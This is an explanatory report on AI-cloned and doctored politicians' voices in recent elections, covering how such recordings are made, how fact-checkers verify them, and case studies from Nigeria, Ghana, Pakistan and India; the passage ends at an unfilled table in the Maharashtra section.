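# AI-generated audio in elections in Africa, South Asia and Latin America

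## How is a fake recording made, and what does it take to check one?

Synthetic audio is speech that an AI model has generated or altered, whether or not anyone means it to deceive. A voice clone is synthetic audio that sounds like a particular person. It is a deepfake if it has a real person saying something they never said, though that term also covers video and images. Such recordings have circulated around elections since at least 2023. In Slovakia that September, a clip of an opposition leader apparently discussing election fraud spread less than 48 hours before the polls opened. In early 2024, voters in the US state of New Hampshire received phone calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. NBC News traced the recording to a magician, who said it took him under 20 minutes to make and cost a dollar. In much of Africa, South Asia and Latin America, fewer people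 can trace a false recording of a politician, and they work in more languages with less money.

### Four ways to make a false recording

*Audio deepfakes*, a guide from the German broadcaster DW, describes text-to-speech in a cloned voice and voice conversion as the two most common techniques. In text-to-speech, the method most people now have in mind, someone types the words and software uses a reference recording of the politician to produce them with that person's timbre and melody. With voice conversion, anyone can record the message, and the software keeps what they said but replaces their voice with the politician's.

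Splicing, which needs no AI, means cutting up real speech and rejoining it so that the speaker appears to say something else, or joining two recordings into a conversation that never took place. Channel 4 News in Britain suspected that a recording Israel released in October 2023 as Hamas radio chatter had been made by joining two recordings, according to *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a 2024 guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). A doctored recording is any recording that someone has changed, with or without AI. The oldest method of faking a voice is human mimicry, which leaves no trace of software because a real person is speaking. A forger can also combine methods, for example by inserting one cloned sentence into a genuine speech or laying cloned audio over real footage.

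Cloning has become much easier in two years. In early 2024 the forensics researcher Hany Farid put the requirement at a minute of someone's speech and a five-dollar monthly subscription, GIJN reported. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, a speech-recognition paper from November 2026, gives *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) as

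 its full title and three to ten seconds as the length of sample that modern systems need. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes cloning from three seconds. Eleven v4, a commercial model that the company ElevenLabs released in September 2026, works from ten, according to Webrazzi's *ElevenLabs, 90'dan fazla dili destekleyen Eleven v4 ve v4 Turbo'yu tanıttı* (2026), a Turkish technology site's report. Ten seconds is a sentence or two of a radio interview, so a candidate for a district council is exposed as well as a president.

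Language coverage varies far more than sample length. Qwen3-TTS covers 10 languages and Eleven v4 more than 90. *OmniVoice* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 581,000 hours of speech in over 600 languages, drawn from openly available collections. Anyone can download the model, but it was tested in at most 102 languages, so it is unclear how good the clones sound in the other 500 or so. Commercial coverage also has gaps. BeyondWords' *supported languages* lists 74 languages for ElevenLabs' earlier v3 model, including Hausa, Chichewa, Swahili, Bengali and Urdu, but not Yoruba or Igbo, two of the largest languages of Nigeria.

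### Checking a clip

Fact-checkers have six main things they can do with a suspicious recording, and they seldom do them in a fixed order.

One way to check a recording is to find out who first posted it. The account's history can show that the clip is a hoax. Analysts traced a fake video of a Ukrainian general to a Telegram channel that claims to share humorous content. This takes time and a working internet connection more than money. Identifying the person who made the clip is harder and may require the police or a cybersecurity specialist, according to GIJN. Clips shared by private message leave no public trail, so newsrooms ask the public to send them in. In Brazil, 24 media organisations in the Comprova project published the same WhatsApp number for this purpose.

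Another way to check a recording is to look for the original. If someone has spliced a speech or dubbed old footage, finding the source can settle the matter. The Ukrainian fact-checkers at StopFake found that the general's video was a real one from the previous year with false sound and imagery added. A sound file has no picture to search with, so the checker needs someone who knows the language to transcribe it. GIJN reported that one user of an audio tool built by the Nigerian fact-checking project Dubawa had to transcribe a clip in mixed English and Hausa by hand. A fully synthetic clip has no original, so failing to find one proves little.

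Asking the speaker takes only a phone call, but a denial is weak evidence because politicians disown genuine recordings as well as fake ones. Testimony from other people who were supposedly in the room is stronger evidence, as is footage that places the speaker somewhere else at the time.

The checker can then compare the voice with known samples, listening for pronunciation, rhythm, breathing and pauses. Native speakers can do this well without equipment. When a crude recording of Biden praising Vladimir Putin's invincibility circulated in 2023, StopFake played it to several Americans, who immediately noticed a wrong vowel in "patriot". This showed that the voice was not Biden's, but not whether software or an impressionist had produced it.

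Software can make the comparison too, but a match is now weak evidence that a recording is genuine. Zhu and colleagues measured voice similarity automatically on a standard English test. Cloned speech scored 0.729 against the sample, higher than the 0.690 for genuine recordings of the same speakers. Comparison also fails for people with little speech on record, since checking a voice may take much more speech than the few seconds needed to clone it. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), a report for the human rights organisation WITNESS, describes a case involving a local journalist in Venezuela for whom reference recordings were too scarce.

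A detector is software that scores how likely a recording is to be synthetic. Error rates can be high and differ between languages, and even a perfect detector would not flag a human mimic. Some detectors recognise only the output of the company that built them. Others charge a fee, such as one multilingual service that cost almost $20 a month in 2024 and had no free trial. Fact-checkers described obstacles beyond price to anlen and Wojciak: some tools need a stable connection, one required the user to program in Python, and many return only a confidence score, which fact-checkers struggle to interpret. In a Sudanese case, experts had difficulty verifying a recorded conversation because their tool could not process the local language. General-purpose chatbots are no substitute for detectors, as most of the popular ones that the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tested between February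 and August 2026 could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*.

Finally, the checker compares the content with known facts. They ask whether this person would say this to these listeners on that date, whether the names and figures are correct, and whether the background noise fits the supposed place. DW recommends working from a transcript here as well. This step costs almost nothing, but it requires someone who follows local politics closely enough to notice a wrong nickname or date.

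Checking a recording takes money and outside experts mainly when it involves detectors or forensic voice comparison. Almost all the other steps, including transcribing the recording, judging the accent and weighing the claim, require knowledge of the speaker's language.

### Verification capacity

Verification capacity is the people, tools, money, language skills and time available to determine whether a recording is genuine. Much of it can be measured by asking how many fact-checkers work in a language and whether they can reach a forensic expert before polling day, pay for a detector, and upload the recording over their internet connection.

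The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries and 70 languages on 1 June 2026. OmniVoice alone covers more than eight times as many languages. The United States had 61 projects at the end of 2025. India has about two dozen, and its population speaks over 120 languages, according to DW. Ten projects opened worldwide in 2025, including one each in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan, while more than thirty stopped publishing.

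Single organisations therefore cover several countries or languages. Africa Check has offices in South Africa, Kenya, Senegal and Nigeria and has worked in over ten countries since 2012, according to Clifford (2026), in *How Africa Check reports on elections*. Dubawa has sections in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Krio, a language of Sierra Leone. The Press Council of South Africa's *Francophone media normalise fact-checking with creativity* reports that the Malian outlet Benbere has published its fact-checks in five local languages since 2019. Benbere also uses radio to reach people who are not online. However, analysing a recording in Bambara takes different skills from publishing a correction in it, and these figures cover only publishing.

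Most fact-checking organisations are small. Of the 141 organisations in 71 countries surveyed for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time staff, 74.5% had budgets under $500,000, and 14.2% ran on less than $20,000 a year. The biggest challenges they named were funding (89.1%), staffing or expertise (37.2%), and access to technology or tools (30.7%). More than a third also said that AI tools worked poorly in languages other than English. The survey has no separate figures for audio, but its ranking suggests that a $20 subscription to a detection tool is a smaller problem than paying someone who can interpret the result.

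Forensic experts are even scarcer. WITNESS runs a rapid-response service that passes suspicious clips from local newsrooms to specialists. In early 2024, it could call on about 40 specialists for cases worldwide.

### Low-resource languages

Developers train speech software on recordings paired with transcripts. A low-resource language is one with little such material, but researchers define the term differently. *Voxtral TTS* (2026), a paper on another cloning model, counts Arabic and Hindi as low-resource. *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, counting a language as low-resource if it has under 100 hours of scripted speech in version 24.0 of Common Voice, a Mozilla project in which volunteers read sentences aloud. By that test, 45 of the 66 languages in the study are low-resource.

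The number of people who speak a language has little to do with how much recorded speech Mozilla Common Voice holds in it. Version 24.0 held 38,932 hours in 289 languages, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* (2025). Tens of millions of people speak Hausa in Nigeria, Niger and beyond, but it accounted for only 12.62 of those hours, from 60 contributors. Volunteers had validated only 4.22 of the Hausa hours, according to the Hausa page of Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 24.0* (2025). Mozilla Common Voice had 0.41 hours, about 25 minutes, of Twi, a major language of Ghana. Yoruba had 8.14 hours in the following release, Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026).

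Borodin and colleagues adopted the 100-hour threshold only to standardise their comparisons. It counts speech in a single collection, and a language may have more recorded speech elsewhere. Voices can also be cloned in languages below the threshold, such as Hausa, which is on ElevenLabs' list.

### Three questions for every recording

Whether a recording was false, whether an AI model made it, and whether it changed anything are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. News reports often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three.

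A recording is false if it misrepresents what the speaker said. An original recording, a witness or something impossible in the content can show this without establishing whether AI was used. The Americans who listened to the Biden clip answered only the question of whether it was false. A detector provides evidence about whether a recording is synthetic, which is a separate question. A synthetic recording need not be false. Indian campaigns, for example, have used cloned voices to deliver politicians' own messages in languages the politicians do not speak.

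The third question is the hardest, and people answer it most loosely. GIJN wrote that the Slovak clip "helped swing the election". DW noted that the candidate had led the polls and then lost, but concluded that it could not tell from its cases whether audio deepfakes influence results. DW's caution is better justified, because a lead can vanish for many reasons. Showing that the clip mattered would require some evidence of how people would have voted without hearing it.

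## What happened in African elections?

Fact-checkers and journalists in Nigeria and Ghana have examined at least seven disputed recordings of politicians' voices from election periods since 2023. Most were probably false, but the evidence that AI produced them is much weaker, partly because several checks relied on a tool whose maker says it does not analyse voices. Documented audio cases are scarce elsewhere in Africa, even in elections in the past year.

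### Nigeria's 2023 election

On 24 February 2023, the day before Nigeria's presidential election, a recording in English spread on Twitter and WhatsApp. In it, Atiku Abubakar, the candidate of the opposition People's Democratic Party, seemed to be planning to rig the vote with his running mate, Ifeanyi Okowa, and Aminu Tambuwal, the state governor who ran his campaign. A voice resembling Atiku's proposed to "find any technology that will be used to make sure I emerge". The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reported that Atiku dismissed the recording as fake.

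The same day, Shibayan (2023) concluded in *FACT CHECK*, an article for the news site TheCable, that someone had made the recording by joining clips from earlier speeches. The conversation was incoherent, with odd pauses and changing background noise, and the word "rig" was not in the voice of any of the three men. Shibayan also ran the file through Deepware, an online deepfake scanner, and reported manipulation of "over 90 percent". The Centre for Democracy and Development's CDD Fact Check used the same scanner, reported a result of 97% fake and also concluded that someone had edited several recordings together. BusinessDay later mentioned a video analysis suggesting that deepfake technology had produced the clip, but did not name the analyst's software.

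The evidence that this conversation never took place is fairly strong, since the faults Shibayan heard are what one would expect from a splice. It would be stronger if either organisation had published the source speeches. It is less clear whether AI was used. Shibayan calls the recording a deepfake, but relies on a dictionary definition that covers any convincing manipulation, including splicing. The stray "rig" might have come from a cloning tool, though another person could just as easily have said it. The evidence supports calling the clip a doctored recording. Hannah Ajakaiye, who led a Nigerian fact-checking project during the campaign, also called it a deepfake in IST's *Q&A* (2024), an interview with the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. She thought a rival campaign could have commissioned it, mainly because of the timing.

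The recording with the largest known audience was published too late to affect the vote. On 1 April 2023, five weeks after polling day, the news site Peoples Gazette released what it presented as a pre-election phone call between Peter Obi, the Labour Party's candidate, and Bishop David Oyedepo, the founder of one of Nigeria's largest churches. A voice resembling Obi's, speaking in English, asks the bishop to speak to Christians in the south-west and in Kwara State, and calls the election "a religious war". The Gazette's Twitter post had 6.9 million views by noon the next day, according to the news agency PRNigeria (2023), and 10.3 million by 10 April, according to BusinessDay.

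Obi said the call was fake, and two of his spokesmen called it a deepfake. But according to News Central's *Nigeria's Labour Party in Disarray Over Alleged Leaked Phone Conversation*, another spokesman said opponents were taking the audio out of context. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the call was fake. Hallmark News' *‘Religious War,’ Obi disowns viral audio, vows to take legal action* reports that Oyedepo said he had never campaigned for any politician.

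The people who tested the call disagreed as well. The Foundation for Investigative Journalism (FIJ), a Nigerian newsroom, ran it through Deepware and concluded that AI had neither generated nor altered it, according to National Daily's *Obi, Oyedepo trending audio*. PRNigeria got the same result with Deepware, then sent the audio to three unnamed voice experts, one in an intelligence service, one in a forensic agency and one in private practice. All three judged the voices real. PRNigeria's own voice-matching test gave 93% for Obi and 84% for Oyedepo, according to a repost by Newmail.

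A Twitter account called Democracy Watchman concluded the opposite. According to BusinessDay, it used dessa-oss, an open-source deepfake detector, and reported that the call was AI-generated. The account also used a video-editing program to look for joins, and said that the 4-minute-17-second clip consisted of four separate recordings.

### A face scanner used on voices

Fact-checkers used Deepware both to condemn the Atiku clip and to clear the Obi call. Deepware explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its scanner samples about one frame of video per second, groups the faces it finds and looks for signs that someone has modified or swapped a face. The company adds, "We do not detect whether the voice is manipulated". A sound recording contains no face, so any number such a scanner returned would not measure anything relevant.

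The FAQ is undated, and the scanner may have worked differently in early 2023. National Daily quoted a description of Deepware's technology as designed for fake content in both "visual and audio communication". But neither Shibayan nor CDD Fact Check reports testing the tool on a genuine recording of the same politicians, which would have been the simplest way to check whether its scores were meaningful.

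Without Deepware's result, the Atiku clip is still very probably false, because it has audible joins and an unexplained extra voice. The "97% fake" score only made that finding seem more precise. FIJ's conclusion about the Obi call is much weaker without Deepware, because it rested mainly on the scanner, supported by FIJ's own judgement that the voices had features almost impossible to replicate in a deepfake. The evidence from PRNigeria's three experts remains, but readers cannot identify them and so cannot assess their methods. Its voice-match scores do not rule out a clone, and PRNigeria conceded that software such as Microsoft's VALL-E could imitate a voice.

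Democracy Watchman's evidence is no better. According to BusinessDay, an anonymous account ran the detector to try to prove that the call was AI-generated. The file had already been compressed several times. BusinessDay found no concrete evidence that the audio was fake. The call may well be genuine, as the campaign's conflicting explanations suggest, but nobody has proved it.

### The Obasanjo clip

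In a recording in English, a voice resembling that of Olusegun Obasanjo, a former president, tells the entertainer Charly Boy and the former governor Donald Duke that young Nigerians should reject the election result. A Twitter post carrying the audio had more than 550,000 views by 5 March 2023, eight days after the vote. TheCable checked the recording without using Deepware.

Olagunju (2023), in *FACT CHECK*, compared the voice in the clip with Obasanjo's using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software computes from voice samples. Samples from the same speaker should produce similar lists. Olagunju compared excerpts from the clip with eight genuine speeches, counting two samples as the same voice if they were at least 80% similar. The clip scored below 80% against all eight speeches, and Olagunju concluded that someone had doctored the audio.

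This is better evidence than a Deepware score because the method at least measures voices and compares the clip with Obasanjo's own speech. However, although Olagunju describes 80% as the generally accepted threshold, a suitable threshold depends on the software and the recordings. Part of the clip sounded like a phone call, whereas the genuine samples came from public functions and national broadcasts, so the phone line could have caused some of the mismatch. Scoring a genuine phone call by Obasanjo in the same way would have shown how much. Olagunju also extended the verdict to everyone in the clip after testing only Obasanjo's voice. The recording is probably false, but the test cannot distinguish a poor clone from a human mimic.

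### Ghana, December 2024

In the last week before Ghana's presidential election, people circulated recordings of both leading candidates, Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia and former president John Mahama, insulting voters. The US fact-checking organisation PolitiFact and the Ghana Fact-checking Coalition, a joint project of the country's fact-checkers, dated the posts and the checks precisely enough to build a timeline.

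| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 December | A "leaked" Bawumia recording appears on Facebook and YouTube. A 27-second Mahama clip spreads on WhatsApp. |
| 4 December | The Bawumia recording appears on TikTok. |
| 5 December | The coalition declares both clips AI-generated. It also rejects another recording, in which Mahama supposedly plots to rig the vote. |
| 6 December | GhanaFact, a separate fact-checking outlet, calls the Bawumia recording "likely to be inauthentic". |
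| 7 December | Ghana votes, and Mahama wins. |

The Bawumia recording is in English. The speaker calls Ghanaians "gullible and weak-minded", says most of them have forgotten the lies his party told in 2016, and urges his listeners to keep promising people "goodies". The coalition compared the recording with five of Bawumia's speeches and heard unnatural changes of pitch and a more polished accent than his (Fact-Check Ghana, *Viral audio claiming Bawumia described Ghanaians as gullible AI-generated*, 2024). Hiya's Deepfake Voice Detector rated it 80% likely to be a deepfake. PolitiFact separately compared it with Bawumia's interviews and speeches and also found that the voice did not match. His campaign did not answer PolitiFact's request for comment.

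The conclusion that the recording is false seems well supported, because two separate comparisons gave the same result. Software probably made it, but this has not been established, so GhanaFact's cautious wording fits the evidence better than the coalition's flat statement that voice cloning had produced it. A detector's score of 80% means an 80% chance that the clip is synthetic only if someone has checked the tool's scores against a large number of similar recordings. Nobody found an original recording or admitted making the clip.

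The coalition had weaker evidence for the Mahama clip. The speaker, also in English, says that Ghanaians "have short memory" and that the party should keep lying to them until it has their votes. According to Fact-Check Ghana's *Viral audio alleging Mahama advocated lying to electorates AI-generated* (2024), the voice was smoother than in two genuine interviews, where Mahama sounded hoarse and deep, but the coalition said this was not enough for a judgement. Deepware, a face scanner, scored the clip as 58% suspicious. Hiya's detector rated it 62% inauthentic but flagged the result as uncertain. The same detector rated two genuine Mahama interviews 99% and 77% authentic, which gives the comparison some value. The coalition concluded that someone had cloned the voice with AI, though "probably false, origin unclear" would have been a fairer summary of this evidence.

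*Viral Mahama election rigging audio false* (Asante, 2024) judged the rigging recording false without needing a detector. In the recording, which a user had posted on X, a man presented as an Electoral Commission official in the Ashanti Region accepts the title "Leading Returning Officer", a post that does not exist. He also says "we are done with nine, and we are left with seven", although the region has 48 constituencies, each with its own returning officer. The numbers are weaker evidence than the title, because a real plot might have covered only 16 constituencies. Both points draw on knowledge of how Ghanaian elections work, and readers can check them, unlike a score from a commercial tool. Asante made no claim about whether AI was involved.

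Fact-checkers quote all seven of the disputed recordings from Nigeria and Ghana in English, so the scarcity of speech data for Hausa, Yoruba or Twi is hardly a factor in these cases. The clearest language problem involved no AI. Someone trimmed the beginning and end from a genuine Mahama speech about vote-buying, so that he seemed to be offering voters 500 cedis each. Adom Online's *Misleading! Ex-President John Mahama did not promise to pay GHC500 to voters* explains that the edit worked because he had used an Akan word that can mean "we" or "they", depending on context. A detector would have correctly identified the voice as genuine, but that would not have helped anyone work out what Mahama had said.

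### The Tinubu voice notes of May 2026

On 27 May 2026 a video spread in Nigeria in which the activist Martins Otse, known as VeryDarkMan, seemed to play three leaked WhatsApp voice notes from President Bola Tinubu. The speaker says in English that he asked Peter Obi to step aside, that he will make insecurity in the south-east worse, and that ending it would cost his party the money it needs to win elections. One TikTok copy had only 211 likes and 25 shares two days later, but others reached Facebook, X and WhatsApp. Nigeria's general election is on 16 January 2027, almost eight months after the video appeared.

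Two fact-checking teams found the original video, which VeryDarkMan had posted on Instagram on 26 May. In it, he plays an old campaign clip of Tinubu telling Nigerians not to re-elect him if he fails to provide electricity. *Presidency goofs, falsely accuses VDM over doctored ‘Tinubu audio’*, published jointly by FactCheckHub and the International Centre for Investigative Reporting, showed that someone had kept the opening and replaced the campaign clip with the voice notes. This proves that the video was doctored and that VeryDarkMan had not played the notes in it, but not whose voice is in them, since a forger could just as well have inserted a genuine voice note.

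Dubawa's *The truth behind VDM’s purported voice note linked to President Tinubu* (2026) has the best evidence on that question. Its fact-checkers heard fast, smooth speech with no audible breaths, and a sentence that breaks off before the voice resumes at a different pitch. Hiya's detector, which scores authenticity out of 100, gave the notes 45, 2 and 48. Two genuine Tinubu speeches scored much higher, at 97 and 77, but only the score of 2 strongly suggests a fake. The comparison is also imperfect because the genuine speeches were television recordings, while a WhatsApp note copied into a TikTok video loses some sound quality before it is tested.

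A second tool rated the audio 25% authentic, but Dubawa had given it the soundtrack of the whole video, which would have included VeryDarkMan's real voice. The tool also listed "unnatural pauses" among its reasons, although Dubawa's staff had heard none. Dubawa concluded that the notes were deepfake audio. They were very probably false, and AI likely produced them. The evidence for AI is stronger here than for any of the 2023 clips.

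On the day the video spread, Tinubu's spokesman, Bayo Onanuga, wrongly called VeryDarkMan the "conveyor and disseminator" of the fake and demanded his prosecution. The ICIR's *Presidency threatens legal action against VDM over alleged Tinubu audio* repeated the attribution, which the ICIR later corrected in a joint check with FactCheckHub. The error remains in at least one reference source. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Audio Sparks Political Controversy in Nigeria*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, names VeryDarkMan as the person who circulated the audio. The entry's summary is labelled as written by AI.

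On 4 June Onanuga announced that police had arrested another man in Benin City, who he said had originated the voice. *Suspect behind fake presidential voice recordings arrested* (Agbo, 2026) reports that the arrest revived criticism of the earlier accusation. The police had issued no statement of their own, and the charges were unknown, when *Police Arrest Suspect Behind AI-Generated ‘Tinubu Audio’ On South-East Insecurity* (Nwokwu, 2026) reported the news. An account from the maker of how he produced the voice would be stronger evidence than any detector score, as it was with the cloned Biden calls in New Hampshire. Onanuga's announcement is much weaker evidence than such an account because it came from the office that had just accused the wrong man.

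Forgers in Nigeria do not depend on audio. In November 2026 Africa Check examined a newspaper front page with a story that Tinubu had promised petrol at 200 naira a litre. The newspaper does not appear to exist (allAfrica, *Nigeria*, 2026).

### South Africa and other countries

South Africa held local elections on 4 November 2026, after many warnings about AI. A week before the vote, a researcher at the Centre for Analytics and Behavioural Change told journalists that cheap tools let malicious actors deceive large numbers of people with highly accurate synthetic media (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AI exacerbates election disinformation, say experts*). The electoral commission had issued a new code of conduct against disinformation in September. Its own survey found that the share of respondents confident they could recognise fake news had fallen from 62% in 2023 to 52%, according to the Institute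 for Security Studies in allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026).

No known fact-check from that campaign concerns a cloned politician's voice. The day after the vote, Africa Check published a warning about a picture of President Cyril Ramaphosa throwing money to people from a car window, which an image detector had rated as very probably AI-generated. That article is also in allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). SAnews' *Government reiterates warning against election misinformation* (2026) reports that a government spokesman complained about false information on 6 November. He described people sharing unverified results and photographs of marked ballot papers, which doesn't require AI.

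There is even less evidence from Kenya; from Malawi and Tanzania, which voted in 2025; and from Uganda and Zambia, which voted in January and August 2026. None of these campaigns has a documented audio case comparable to those from Nigeria and Ghana. The closest is a deepfake in which Zambia's president, Hakainde Hichilema, appeared to announce that he would not seek re-election. Ajakaiye mentioned it in the March 2024 interview, so it was circulating more than two years before Zambians voted. Ajakaiye also said people were using deepfakes as a weapon in Kenya, but gave no example.

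There may be more recordings than the few published cases suggest, because in Ajakaiye's experience audio deepfakes in Nigeria spread mainly on WhatsApp. The voice notes in the Tinubu case drew attention partly because a presidential spokesman denounced them on X. A cloned voice of a district candidate, speaking a language that no fact-checking project covers, could circulate until polling day without any fact-checker hearing of it. Nothing published so far shows how often this has happened.

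## What happened in South Asian elections?

In South Asia, forgers have more often taken real footage of a politician and replaced the voice, whereas most of the disputed Nigerian and Ghanaian recordings were audio only. Fact-checkers can often find the original footage, which gives them firmer proof that a clip is false than anyone had for the Bawumia recording. Parties in Pakistan and India have also published synthetic speech in their own leaders' voices, which can make it harder to judge a leader's later claim that a recording is fake.

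### Imran Khan's voice, with and without permission

On 17 December 2023 Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), the party of the jailed former prime minister Imran Khan, ended a five-hour online rally with a four-minute speech in his cloned voice. According to Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* (2023), Khan sent a shorthand script through his lawyers, the party expanded it in his style, and a tool from ElevenLabs turned the text into speech. A caption appeared at intervals with the words "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes". More than 4.5 million people watched the rally. Sloan's *Things are absolutely bonkers in Pakistan right now* (2024) reports that another speech in Khan's cloned voice declared victory on 9 February 2024, the day after Pakistan's general election.

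On 7 February, the day before the vote and between those two speeches, an audio clip in Urdu spread on X and Facebook. In it, a voice resembling Khan's says that the police and the Election Commission are compromised and that PTI will boycott the election. The party called the audio fake the same day. One post had 172,200 views when the Pakistani outlet Soch Fact Check examined it.

Soch could not test the clip and said only that it was "likely AI-generated". *AI Voice Clone Of Imran Khan Falsely Claims He Is Boycotting Polls* (Gandhi, 2024) was more definite, although the one detector it used gave only a 59% chance that the voice was synthetic. *Imran Khan's PTI to boycott polls* (Logically Facts, 2024) has the strongest evidence. Tanmay Srivastava, an audio forensics specialist, heard a monotone delivery, mechanical "s" sounds and white noise that seemed to have been added afterwards. A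 team at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur then ran four detection models, which together indicated with high confidence that the clip was synthetic, with one giving it the maximum score of 1.

The clip was therefore very probably synthetic, but so were messages that Khan had approved. Gandhi notes that Khan's verified account posted AI voice messages throughout the run-up to the vote. A perfect detector would have flagged those too, and the stilted delivery that normally gives a clone away was by then usual in Khan's campaign audio. The important question was whether Khan had approved the words, and only his lawyers and his party could answer it, because his prison allowed almost no pictures or recordings out. When PTI called the audio fake, it was in effect saying that Khan had not authorised it, and outsiders had to take its word. A caption like the one in December would not have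 helped much, because a forger could have copied it.

The denial holds up because PTI did not boycott the election, and independents it backed won 93 of the 264 seats. Gandhi also cites a video posted on Khan's account on 7 February, in which he urges people to vote. But Khan had recorded it before he went to prison in August 2023, so it could not show what he wanted six months later. A subtler forgery, such as a fake clip of Khan withdrawing his support for a single candidate, would have been much harder to rule out.

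### A new voice on real footage

Videos of other PTI figures also contained false boycott announcements. In one that spread on 7 February, Muhammad Basharat Raja, a candidate, complains of harassment and then says he is boycotting the election on Khan's call. Soch Fact Check found the original, which Raja had posted on 1 February. The two match until 2 minutes 28 seconds, when the voice in the false version changes. On polling day, another video appeared to show Sher Afzal Marwat, a senior vice-president of the party, endorsing the boycott in Urdu. Soch Fact Check traced the footage to a 29 January statement in which Marwat recommended a fellow candidate. One post of the false version had more than 477,700 views.

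A third video, also in Urdu, used December footage of Khan's lawyer Naeem Haider Panjutha. According to Soch Fact Check, the video drew about 200 views and came from an X account that had two followers and a name one letter different from his.

To make these videos, a forger takes real footage, writes new words, produces them in a voice like the speaker's and replaces the original audio. The Marwat video has false audio throughout, but the Raja video keeps the first two minutes of the original, and this genuine complaint lends the false ending some credibility. The speaker's mouth no longer matches the words after the audio is replaced, which Soch noticed in both the Marwat and Panjutha videos. Some forgers correct this with software that redraws the lips.

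The originals prove that all three videos are false, but not that AI produced the new voices. Soch Fact Check published no detector scores for any of them. Raja said his video was made with AI. Soch said the Panjutha video was doctored or "could be a deepfake", which is about right. Its case against a similar video of the PTI politician Yasmin Rashid is weaker where it relies on the availability of cloning tools, which shows only that someone could have used one.

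The boycott story did not depend on AI either. According to The Express Tribune's *Fractious poll fertile ground for disinformation* (2024), false boycott claims also targeted PML-N, the party of Khan's rival Nawaz Sharif, and one of the videos circulating in his case was an old one.

Forgers still alter recordings of real speeches outside elections. In 2025, a clip with more than 320,000 views replaced part of a rally speech by Sohail Afridi, chief minister of Pakistan's Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province. Geo Fact Check's *Doctored audio misrepresents KP CM Sohail Afridi's speech at PTI rally* found his real words more than two and a half hours into the party's livestream. CyberPeace's *Manipulated audio falsely attributes remark on Pakistan-Türkiye-Saudi Arabia alliance to PM Modi* compared a false version of Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi's August 2026 Independence Day address with the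 full recording and the official transcript. Both checks worked because the whole speech had been published, but a candidate who speaks at a village meeting may have no such record.

### India's general election of 2024

India voted in seven phases between 19 April and 1 June 2024. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit takes suspicious clips from the public through a WhatsApp tipline. In *Year of elections*, its head, Raina, says the unit saw fewer deepfakes during the election but more videos with synthetic audio tracks. Raina uses "deepfake" only for convincing AI media and calls cruder edits "cheapfakes", many of which had an AI voice over conventionally edited pictures. The unit received "hundreds" of unique audio and video files, most of them video. Raina does not give separate figures for synthetic sound and synthetic pictures, so the size of the gap is unknown.

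*2024 Elections Report* (Jacob, 2024) gives figures from the fact-checking site BOOM, which published 258 election fact-checks in English, Hindi and Bangla between March and May. Twelve involved AI-generated claims, of which nine were voice clones and three were what Jacob calls deepfakes. These numbers are consistent with Raina's account, but they are small, and BOOM is a partner of the unit, so the two sources are not fully independent.

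Mayank Vatsa, who led the Jodhpur team that tested the Khan clip, told BOOM's reporters that he had expected to process 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes but received about 800 to 1,000 in three months. He thought one reason was that most research had focused on English, leaving Hindi and other Indian languages expensive to fake. That may explain the shortage of convincing video, but it explains less about audio, since two of BOOM's cases used cloned voices of Hindi news anchors to present invented opinion polls.

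One of the few cases involving a conversation appeared days before Delhi voted in May. In a supposed phone call, the member of parliament Swati Maliwal tells the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee how someone assaulted her at the Delhi chief minister's residence and asks him not to make a video about it. Two detectors, Itisaar and Contrails, classed the call as AI-generated. That is probably correct, but Jacob reports no original recording and no statement from either speaker to confirm it. Maliwal had accused one of the chief minister's aides of assault, which made the call easier to believe.

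Listeners hardly needed a detector to recognize other clones as fake. In April, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake of Rahul Gandhi Swearing-In as PM Spreads Misinformation* (2024), a voice resembling that of Rahul Gandhi, a leader of the opposition Congress party, was heard taking the oath as prime minister. The ceremony could not have happened because India had not finished voting.

Parties used the same technology openly. In February 2024 the AIADMK, a party in Tamil Nadu, posted an audio clip in the voice of its former leader Jayaram Jayalalithaa, who died in 2016. Voters also received phone calls from AI imitations of their local representatives, according to Counterview (2024). New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections* describes a parody song that Congress made with a clone of Modi's voice and posted on Instagram. Modi had obviously not agreed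 to it, but few people were likely to believe he had really sung a reworked pop song called "Thief". The phone calls are more troubling because a voter who believes the representative is speaking has been misled, even if the representative approved every word.

### The Maharashtra bitcoin recordings

On 19 November 2024, the day before Maharashtra's state election, the official X account of Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) posted four voice-note clips. The party presented them as proof that two opposition leaders, Supriya Sule and Nana Patole, were using bitcoin from a 2018 fraud case to pay for campaigning. The other supposed speakers were Gaurav Mehta, who worked for an audit firm, and Amitabh Gupta, a former police commissioner of Pune. Ravindranath Patil, a former police officer, had made the allegation and said someone had sent him the notes. The Week (2024) reports that a BJP spokesman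 repeated the accusation at a press conference and that Sule complained to the Election Commission and the state police.

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit ran the clips through several detectors. *Audio clips of Sule & Patole shared by BJP likely AI-generated* (Baruah, 2024) has the fullest results. The Patole clip was apparently in Marathi, the state's main language. The published checks do not include the language of the other clips.

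| Clip | Detector results | What listeners noticed |
|---|---|---|
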